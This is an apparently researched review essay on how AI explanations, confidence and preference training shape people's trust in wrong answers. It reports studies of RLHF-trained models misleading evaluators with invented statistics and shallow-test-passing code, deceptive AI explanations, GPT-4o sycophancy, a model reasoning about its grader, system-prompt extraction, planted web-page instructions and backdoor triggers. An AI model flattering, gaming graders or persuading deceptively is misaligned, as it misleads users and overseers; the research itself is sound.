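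People who saw the diagram may have checked less because they felt the answers had already been checked. One participant didn't verify the answers because the AI seemed to "summarize all key information". Similarly, a person in Warren and colleagues' interviews thought that high confidence meant the AI had checked its answer. Yet people who saw the diagram were also the least confident in their own answers. They got about as many questions right as people who checked more, which suggests that checking did little good on questions this hard.

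The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences. Each level had a different kind of graphic and a different way of calculating uncertainty, so the diagram's format, rather than its level of detail, might have discouraged checking. The researchers argue that each level needs its own method and display in practice, which makes the comparison realistic.

### Showing the steps behind an answer

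Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, also saw people treat a diagram as reassurance. The researchers built LinkQ, a tool that answers questions from a knowledge graph (a database of facts stored as links between things). A language model turns the user's question into a formal query, and the database supplies the result. LinkQ shows its current step, a diagram of the query and a table of the items it is looking up. The researchers meant these displays to help people catch mistakes.

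Fourteen specialists in data science and AI used LinkQ for 60 to 90 minutes each while thinking aloud. The researchers warned them that LinkQ could be wrong and chose some questions that it tended to get wrong. Participants still often believed its mistakes, and some invented reasons for them. When LinkQ answered that *Gladiator* had won the Oscar for best picture in 2023, one person remembered that the film was old but wondered whether the recent sequel explained the answer. Another thought it made sense when LinkQ wrongly reported no security flaws in Google Chrome, because Chrome "probably has a lot of support".

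People who knew knowledge graphs well studied the query diagram and tended to believe the result if the diagram matched what they expected. One was certain the answer would be correct before LinkQ had run the query. People with little experience of knowledge graphs almost never looked at the query. The favourite display was the one showing LinkQ's progress. Li and colleagues think it was probably the main cause of overconfidence, because it made the model seem to be doing each step properly.

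The researchers heard people talk themselves into accepting wrong answers, so the study can show how overconfidence happens. Four participants accepted answers without any checking, while seven followed links to the sources and five looked up related facts. The study can't show how common overconfidence is, or whether the displays caused it, since nobody used LinkQ without them and people also explain away mistakes in plain text. Three of the 14 participants had helped with LinkQ's early design, which may have made them more favourable to it.

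Some of the extra trust was also justified. In a separate test on 120 questions, LinkQ got about 78% right, compared with about 28% for GPT-4 on its own. But anyone who stopped checking LinkQ's answers because the steps looked right would still have accepted a wrong answer to more than one question in five.

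## Do persuasive explanations change decisions or only ratings?

Many of the experiments on tone and layout end with a questionnaire, so they can't show whether an explanation changes decisions. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) measured decisions in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Half of their 320 participants predicted whether secondary-school students had passed a class, based on facts such as study time and absences. The other half predicted whether adults earned more than $108,000 a year.

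Everyone also saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 68% of the time for students and 74% for earnings. One group in each task saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation, which the researchers requested in a neutral style, in "a persuasive style", or in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". The AI listed reasons such as a student's record of passing earlier classes when asked for a neutral style, and described one woman as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph" when asked for propaganda.

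Each person made 20 decisions. The explanations appeared word by word, and people could answer only once the text was complete. After each decision, they learned whether they were right. Marusich and colleagues registered three predictions before running the experiment.

| Registered prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| More persuasive explanations lower accuracy | No significant difference between the four versions (p = 0.44) |
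| More persuasive explanations raise reliance | The version affected reliance (p = 0.03), but the neutral explanation raised it most |
| More persuasive explanations make people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy | No evidence of this |

People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The persuasive style produced a slightly smaller increase, which could be due to chance (p just under 0.09), and the increase for the propaganda style was smaller still. The researchers suggest that people may not have found the propaganda convincing. The propaganda style tested bad arguments as much as strong persuasion, so the result can't show what a skilful persuader would achieve.

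The remaining findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so people became worse at telling the two apart. People took longest to decide after reading the propaganda. About 30% of people given no explanation or a neutral one were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those given either persuasive style, but that difference could be due to chance.

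If an explanation raises agreement by 5 points for both right and wrong predictions, and the AI is right 70% of the time, people's accuracy rises by only 2 points. With 80 people per version and 20 decisions each, the experiment rules out a large effect on accuracy but could easily have missed a change of 2 or 3 points in either direction.

Jones and colleagues found that without feedback, people hardly adjusted to a bad adviser, so the increase in reliance could be larger in ordinary use, where nobody points out the mistakes.

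### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Several early studies found that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. But in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so people could improve simply by following it more often. In one study, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%.

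Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people were. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone with AI help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, which either highlighted the words or phrases in a review that supported the answer or gave a short written argument for the answer to a logic question. About 100 people saw each version of each task, and they earned more for correct answers.

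Explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time without an explanation and 88% with the standard explanation. In the beer and logic tasks, explanations helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Book reviews were an exception, because when the AI was wrong about one, people were about 5 points more accurate with an explanation. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious errors taught them to rely on the AI less. In the beer task, 70% of people who saw phrases highlighted by an expert found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the people who saw the highlights weren't significantly more accurate.

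In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that such studies had tested explanations that were hardly worth checking.

1. A person who receives an AI's answer can follow it, ignore it and solve the problem alone, or check it.
2. Each option has a benefit, which depends on the chance of being right and on what a right answer is worth, and a cost in time and effort. Following the AI costs almost nothing, but the person also takes on its mistakes.
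3. People tend to choose the option with the best balance of benefit and cost, though not always consciously.
4. An explanation changes that choice only if it makes checking noticeably cheaper.
5. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance when the problem is hard and the explanation is easy to check. They should make little difference when the problem is easy anyway, or when checking the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem.

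Suppose the AI is right with probability a, a right answer is worth B, and checking costs c and catches every mistake. Checking is then better than simply following the AI when (1 − a)B > c. If the AI is right 80% of the time, checking is worth 10 cents per question when a right answer pays 50 cents, but 0.2 cents when it pays 1 cent. Checking becomes more worthwhile when a good explanation lowers c or higher stakes raise B.

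Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its explanation was the path it had supposedly taken. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

| Change | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Path highlighted on an easy or medium maze | No clear change |
| Path highlighted on a hard maze | Fell |
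| Path written out as "left, up, right" and so on | No clear change |
| Path on a hard maze turns blue where it crosses a wall | 0%, in a group of 15 people |
| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | Fell |

The results mostly fit the argument, but the researchers had also expected the highlighted path to help on medium mazes. In the last of the five studies, people valued explanations more when they were easier to understand and when the mazes were harder.

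But a maze is an unusually favourable case. Readers can judge the answer from the highlighted path alone, because an exit is right if a path reaches it without crossing a wall. Few chatbot explanations let readers check the answer this way. In the Mercury example, readers can easily confirm that Mercury is closest to the Sun, but doing so doesn't reveal the mistake. An explanation that listed the temperatures of both planets would be more like a highlighted path.

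The cost-benefit argument can explain why Bansal and colleagues found no overall gain. Judging a review took people about 17 seconds, so highlighted words could save them little effort. The argument doesn't explain why explanations made people accept more wrong answers, since an explanation that isn't worth checking should change nothing. Persuasion could explain that increase. The written directions in the maze study didn't raise overreliance, perhaps because "left, up, right" gives people no reasons that could persuade them, unlike an argument about a logic question.

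To improve decisions, an explanation also has to tell people something they don't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies. In one, all three kinds of explanation helped people detect deceptive texts. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and none of the explanations added much to what they could see for themselves, so it is unsurprising that their accuracy barely improved.

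### The average effect on accuracy

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on classifiers. People who got an AI's answer with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help. But most of that benefit came from the answer. People who saw an explanation too did only 0.09 standard deviations better than those who saw the answer alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16, 7,706 people). In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, where the standard deviation in people's accuracy was about 5 or 6 points, that gain would be about half a percentage point.

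Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it could be due to chance. The kind of explanation made no significant difference, whether it listed the factors that mattered most, showed similar cases or described what would change the answer.

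The newest synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. AI agents found and read the studies, and the October 2026 version includes 420 papers. People with AI help outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

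In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, the gain over people working alone was larger in studies where the AI explained its answers. They compared different studies with each other, and those with explanations may also have had better AI systems or easier tasks, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict Haag. They call the analysis exploratory, and it doesn't compare explained answers with unexplained ones. Haag's 0.09 therefore remains the better estimate of what an explanation adds, at least for classifiers.

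### Stories that convince without changing decisions

In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) found high ratings but no sign of a change in decisions. They used GPT-4 to write short stories from a common type of chart that shows how much each fact, such as a loan applicant's savings, pushed an AI towards its prediction. In a survey, 66 members of the public called the story a convincing interpretation of the AI's prediction in 93.2% of cases.

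In another survey, 68 people played the part of a bank employee and answered the same questions with stories and with charts.

| | Story | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the best summary of the AI's reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predicted how a change would affect the AI's decision | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Identified the statement that matched the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Made the same credit decision as the AI | 44.1% | 44.1% |

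The stories clearly helped people understand the AI's reasons, but people didn't agree with its decision more often. Each person made only one credit decision with each format, so the study could have missed a true difference of 15 points. Both formats might also have influenced people equally, which the study couldn't detect because nobody made the decision without an explanation.

Even so, convincing stories might not change decisions, because people were judging whether a story explained the AI's behaviour, not whether the AI was right. In a third survey, 82 people saw pictures that an AI had misidentified, such as a lighthouse it had taken for a missile. GPT-4 suggested that a cloud near the lighthouse might look like the trail of a launch. People knew that every one of the AI's answers was wrong, yet in 75.4% of cases they found such stories at least as convincing as the ones they had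 written themselves.

Ratings of speed were misleading too. In the survey with the credit decisions, 72.1% of people favoured the stories for speed, but they took 10.6% longer to answer with them.

### Beliefs before and after a deceptive explanation

In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, people answered only after seeing the AI's prediction, so some of those who agreed with it would have given the same answer anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, warns that agreement alone can't separate these people from those who changed their answer because of the AI. Researchers can tell them apart by asking people for an answer both before and after they see the AI's.

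*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested how an AI's explanations affected 1,192 Americans' ratings of whether statements were true. Each person rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI labelled the statement true or false, and the person could revise their rating. About half of the participants saw only the label, while the others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. Half of the labels were deliberately wrong, and the reasons given for them were deceptive.

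Wrong labels raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and deceptive reasons added another 0.32. For true headlines, the published falls in belief are 1.72 points from wrong labels and another 0.72 from deceptive reasons. The form of the statistical model suggests that these two figures are differences from the results for false headlines. If so, the actual falls were nearer 1.0 and 0.4. Under either interpretation, the label produced about 70% of the shift and the reason about 30%.

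The paper's title refers to a different comparison, in which people changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues did not preregister this analysis. They suggest that deceptive explanations may have had a larger effect because they are more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that deceptive explanations had more room to change ratings, since someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only 1 point but down by 3.

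The researchers also checked whether each argument was logically valid, meaning that the AI's verdict would have to be right if the explanation were true. For example, if an AI says that Mercury is the hottest planet because spacecraft have visited it, the argument is invalid because spacecraft could have visited Mercury even if it weren't the hottest. When the AI said a false headline was true, people believed the headline 0.35 points less if the argument was invalid. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that people notice many errors in reasoning.

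However, the result for true headlines doesn't fit. The AI argued that these headlines were false, so people who recognized an invalid argument should have kept more of their belief in the headline. Instead, belief was an estimated 0.31 points lower when the argument was invalid, though this difference could be due to chance. Each headline also had only one deceptive explanation, so valid and invalid arguments were compared across different headlines, and those with invalid arguments may have been less believable to begin with.

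At least one trivia item was also mislabeled. The researchers counted "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treated the AI's statement that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The results for headlines don't depend on this item.

### When ratings predict behaviour

People who trust an AI more do follow it more. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that clinicians' attitudes to AI consistently predicted whether they accepted its recommendations. But the link can be weak. In an experiment with 224 dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, trust explained only 5.8% of the variation in how strongly they relied on the AI's advice. More trusting dermatologists were more likely to adopt correct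 advice and less likely to keep their own correct judgment when the advice was wrong. (The paper says that trust explained 24% and 21% of the variation in these two tendencies, but its own test statistics imply about 6% and 4%.)

These results compare different people. They show that a trusting doctor will probably accept more advice than a wary one, but not that an explanation that raises trust will change either doctor's behaviour. To test that, researchers have to vary the explanation or the AI's manner and measure both ratings and behaviour.

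*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* measured how sources affect both ratings and decisions. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, sources moved the two measures in opposite directions. A source can make an answer look well supported and also give people the information they need to reject it.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warm and how personalised an AI's conversation was. In every version, 38% to 44% of participants switched from approval to rejection after talking to the AI. Of the kinds of trust the study measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted the final decision. A friendly tone that makes people like an AI more may therefore not change their decisions.

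Ratings predict behaviour less well when the behaviour requires more than agreement. In the experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), talking to a persuasive AI made people up to 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the AI's effects on attitudes did not correlate with its effects on signing. Telling the AI to provide information had a relatively large effect on attitudes but not on signing.

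A persuader can be good at changing both attitudes and behavior. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI changed attitudes more than professional fundraisers did, and in a separate experiment it was also better at getting people to donate real money. The researchers gave the AI a strategy designed to increase donations, so its success doesn't show that whatever changes an attitude will also produce a donation.

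People may also use an AI for reasons unrelated to trust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more but relied more on AI, partly because they found it socially easier to ask. Less convincing explanations might lower these students' trust in the AI without reducing how often they use it.

Feedback makes ratings and behaviour match more closely. When Jones and colleagues gave students feedback, the students rated bad advisers lower and relied on them less. Without feedback, students in the third experiment still rated bad advisers as less persuasive and more deceptive, but did not rely on them significantly less. They seem to have sensed that something was wrong without knowing which answers to reject.

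A rating is therefore most likely to predict a decision when both concern the same claim, as in Danry and colleagues' experiment, and when acting on it takes no extra effort. Ratings of an explanation's clarity, or of trust in the system as a whole, are less directly related to the decision. Even a rating that predicts acceptance is little evidence that the decision is correct. In the medical review, more experienced clinicians trusted AI less than junior ones did, which is roughly appropriate because they usually perform better on their own. But individual clinicians often couldn't tell which of the AI's recommendations were wrong.

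## Why do AI systems write persuasively when nobody asks them to?

Danry and colleagues set out to produce deceptive explanations. Ordinary chatbots aren't asked to deceive, yet they often add footnotes, praise and confident phrases to their answers, including wrong ones. The most likely reason is that companies train chatbots on people's judgments of their answers, and people can judge only how good an answer looks to them.

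### How preference training works

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

1. A company takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it to imitate good answers written by people or by other models.
2. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person chooses the better one. People do this for many thousands of pairs.
3. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score.
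4. The first model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. After each round, the training software adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

AI writing can become persuasive at the first step, because a model that imitates expert writing picks up its assured tone and citations as well as its facts. Ibrahim and colleagues call this expert mimicry. They mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented.

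The second step adds a direct incentive. Reward models usually assume that a person will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Suppose raters choose a right answer over an equally convincing wrong one 70% of the time. When two answers are equally correct, suppose they choose one with footnotes over one without 65% of the time, and a confident one over a hesitant one 65% of the time. If these effects add up, being right is worth 0.85 points, and footnotes and confidence are worth 0.62 each. A wrong answer with both features then scores 0.39 points more than a right answer with neither, and raters would choose it 60% of the time.

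The raters in this invented example reward accuracy more than either footnotes or confidence. But a model can add footnotes and confidence to any answer, even when it can't work out the right one. On those questions, a more convincing style may be the only way to raise its score.

### What raters prefer

Several studies suggest that real raters have such preferences. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long-winded or sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues (2023), who did the work on sycophancy, also found that a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings to replies that took their side in a quarrel, and training a model on those ratings would have passed on the same preference.

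Citations have a similar advantage. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 24,000 conversations with AI systems that search the web, along with about 12,000 votes on which of two systems did better. People tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. The researchers did not control how many citations each answer had, so answers with more citations may have appealed to people for other reasons too. Still, the result fits the experiments in which few people opened the sources.

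Citations raised trust only slightly in those experiments, and a reader would hardly notice the effect. But a reward model trained on enough votes can learn it, and training then rewards citations in every answer the language model writes.

Length and formatting raise the same problem on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. Its operators estimated how much these features shift the rankings, using a method they call style control. They add the differences in length and formatting between the two answers to a formula like the one above, to separate the effect of style on the votes from the effect of everything else. The method can overcorrect when an answer is longer because it contains more useful information. The rankings matter because companies use such votes to evaluate, train and advertise their models, as Wen and colleagues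 point out.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

A preference for convincing answers may not do much harm if training also makes the answers more accurate. To test whether it does, Wen and colleagues trained small models with ordinary RLHF and compared how well people could judge the answers before and after training. They did not tell the models to deceive people, whereas Sharma and colleagues had explicitly told their model to do so when measuring whether it could mislead people.

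In the first task, a model read a passage, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version on people's ratings of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. Then 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage and earned twice as much for a correct decision.

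In the second task, a model wrote programs, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. They could run it and write their own tests. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated a hurried evaluator by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

| | Questions, trained on ratings of arguments | Questions, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | Programs |
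|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| People's error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs people approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their outputs more often and made more mistakes in judging them. In the first column, evaluators did worse than a coin toss.

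If the share of right answers stayed the same, the published figures imply that evaluators in the first column wrongly accepted about 11 more answers in every 100 and wrongly rejected about 5 more, so they became worse at telling right from wrong, not just more willing to approve. In the other two columns, nearly all the extra mistakes were wrong outputs that people accepted.

The evaluators made at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes for questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. Because the training method was the same, this is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem.

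The trained models used techniques that earlier sections showed to be persuasive. Both the original and the trained model invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. On a question about funding for open-access journals, the trained model produced quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model also contradicted itself less than the original, which sometimes revealed its mistakes by starting with a defense of one answer and ending with a defense of the other.

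The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of these tests, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. This happened even when the trained model passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model.

Two features of the experiment probably made the effect larger than it would be elsewhere. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely on the model's argument. The programming reward was also designed to favour passing easy tests. Companies use much larger models and combine several reward signals, some of which check whether an answer is correct.

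### Training a model to be warm

A company may also train a model for a particular tone, which can unintentionally affect accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained for warmth became less reliable and more sycophantic.

The researchers had answers rewritten in a warmer style, with empathy, reassurance, validation of the person's feelings and the inclusive "we", as if the person were a trusted friend. The rewritten answers had to keep every factual detail and be about as long as the originals. If they did, learning false facts from the new examples was not what made the models less reliable.

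Yazan and colleagues' warm chatbot gave the same answers as their neutral one, so its warmth could affect only how people responded. But training a model to be warm can change the answers themselves. Users may then get more wrong answers, and the warm tone may also make them more likely to accept those answers.

One possible explanation is that warm people often avoid contradicting someone who is upset, and a model that imitates their style picks up this habit. A useful comparison would be a model trained on answers rewritten in a cold style. If it became equally unreliable, the cause would be the retraining rather than the warmth.

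### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how preference training went wrong in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

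Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this signal favoured agreeable answers and that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Training adds up several weighted signals, so a new one can reduce the influence of the others even if nobody alters them.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the model's sycophancy before releasing it. Its automatic tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. A small trial suggested that users liked the new model, and OpenAI released it based on that result. But the trial, like the new reward signal, measured whether users liked the answers, so it was unlikely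 to reveal that the model had become too eager to please them.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. That would explain why the company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and why it got past the trial, since a compliment can please someone today and annoy them after a week. But long-term satisfaction still measures what people like, and someone can be satisfied for years with an adviser who never corrects them.

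These statements are the best evidence that preference training has caused sycophancy in a deployed system, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed.

The standing instructions may also have contributed to the flattery. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted them before and after the withdrawal, and to have found differences that could explain it. OpenAI used new instructions to reduce the harm while it prepared to restore the old model. But instructions can suppress a habit that came from training, so OpenAI's use of them doesn't show where the flattery came from.

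OpenAI's model flattered users even though the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune it was concerning that the company had released a model with goals so different from the ones it wanted.

### What developers reported in 2026

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. Anthropic publishes results from such tests for its Claude models in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Its *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It defines sycophancy as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition" and reports less of it than in earlier Claude models. The model also made fewer false claims to have finished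 a task.

To measure this, Anthropic had an AI investigator probe each model in about 4,100 sessions, while another AI scored the model's behaviour. The company advises using the scores mainly to compare models, because the absolute scores depend on which situations it chose to test. The scoring AI was an earlier Claude model, which may have overlooked some kinds of flattery it was prone to itself.

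Reducing sycophancy may make a model too harsh. The Anthropic card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, reports "markedly improved" sycophancy but slightly more replies that were too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The September model also did worse on this measure than Claude Mythos 5, and it was less warm. Developers who train on ratings have to watch for both flattery and harshness, since a model can learn to please a judge who dislikes flattery by finding fault with everything.

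A low sycophancy score is weak evidence about whether a model persuades people in other ways. Wen and colleagues' models misled people with invented statistics and tidy arguments, without needing to praise or agree with them. On factual questions without web access, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Claude Mythos 5, and it gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Readers therefore had more wrong answers to catch, however neutral the tone.

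Some recent models also reason openly about who will judge their work. Anthropic found that in long programming tasks, Claude Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in most attempts at the start of reinforcement learning, though the tasks didn't mention one. In training on honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, the rate was about 5% by the end. Anthropic thinks most of these cases involved no attempt to exploit the grader, but a model that considers what would satisfy a grader could learn to write for that grader, whether it is a person or another AI.

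### Side effects, operators and attackers

Persuasive framing can come from instructions as well as training. An operator (a company that builds a product on an AI model) can ask for it, and so can an attacker who slips instructions into something the AI reads. Any of these could produce the same confident, flattering answer, so readers can't identify the source from the wording alone.

The evidence from deployed systems is strongest for side effects of training, because OpenAI investigated its own product and had no obvious reason to invent the fault. Even there, the flattery was an unintended result of a deliberate choice to make the default personality feel "more intuitive and effective".

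Operators can train a model to be more persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, but there is much less evidence about what commercial operators actually do. In tests before release, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 complied more often than recent Claude models when an operator told it to state something it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low. These tests show what an operator could get the model to do, but not how many operators try. Anthropic also tested whether a version without safeguards could run an influence campaign, but called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

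When developers report on attackers, they mainly cover how well models resist planted instructions. For example, an attacker might hide text in a web page that tells any AI reading it to recommend a certain product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, resistance to malicious instructions in outside material rose from 96.23% with the previous model to 99.79%, cutting the failure rate from about 1 in 27 to 1 in 480. Real attackers may be more or less inventive than the simulated ones, and the tests cover instructions of every kind, not just instructions to persuade.

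The origin also affects how easily developers can detect the problem. Wen and colleagues tested a method that examines a model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a hidden trigger appeared. It did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model, which had become misleading through ordinary training.

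## What helps people judge an answer on its merits?

People can avoid some persuasive wrong answers by accepting fewer answers overall, but they will also reject more right ones. A remedy improves judgement only if it increases discrimination, the gap between how often people follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones. To do that, it usually has to make people examine answers they would otherwise have accepted.

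### How often people question an answer

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 98,007 conversations, mostly with ChatGPT, that people had shared publicly or agreed to release. They used a language model to sort people's replies to checkable claims and recommendations from the AI. In 28.7% of the 368,644 replies, people asked for support or disputed the answer. In the rest, they carried on without visible doubt.

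The 28.7% figure doesn't measure how often people fact-check, because the transcripts don't record clicks on links or searches elsewhere, and the figure leaves out people who left without replying. In Warren and colleagues' survey, most people said they verified AI answers at least some of the time, mainly by looking elsewhere or inspecting sources. But the 28.7% also includes people who asked something like "Are you sure?", which relies on the system that made the claim to check it.

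A minority of conversations contained much of the questioning. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, people questioned 71% or more of the answers. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing (5.2%), perhaps because programmers soon find out when code doesn't run.

Many answers also gave people little to check. About 32% mentioned research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Biswas and Lin's software overcounted the mentions of authority, and correcting for this lowers the ratio between the two from about 24 to 1 to about 16 to 1. The true ratio is probably lower still, because the released records leave out some sources that people may have seen on screen.

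### Habits that accompany overreliance

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in people's behaviour as they worked. They asked 77 participants to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen with help from GPT-4, which they had instructed to include plausible errors and defend them if challenged. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting.

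In the trip task, people who kept more of the errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept fewer errors copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. In the ranking task, people who relied heavily on the AI went back to its answer for each item, while others read it once and then worked alone. People who relied less on the AI also tended to read the task carefully before starting.

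Nine people in a high-reliance group paused for a long time before typing a question to the AI. Some were challenging its answer, and one wrote, "it convinced me". People can therefore ask the AI to justify its answer because they doubt it, and still end up relying on it too much.

These are correlations, and some are nearly true by definition, since anyone who pastes a summary full of planted errors without editing it will hand in those errors. Liu and colleagues suggest that software could detect these habits and intervene, for example by highlighting names and numbers in pasted text. They acknowledge they have too little data to build a reliable detector, and someone who pastes quickly may have checked the answer elsewhere.

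### Making people think before they see the answer

An older approach is to interrupt everyone with what researchers call a cognitive forcing function. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make professionals pause before committing to a decision.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ways of presenting an AI's advice to 199 people who looked at photographs of meals. They had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or make their own choice first, which they could then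 revise.

The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove. The second row is calculated from the published averages, so it is approximate.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Extra step first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions followed | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Right suggestions followed | n/a | 72% | 67% |
| Correct choices when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct choices overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

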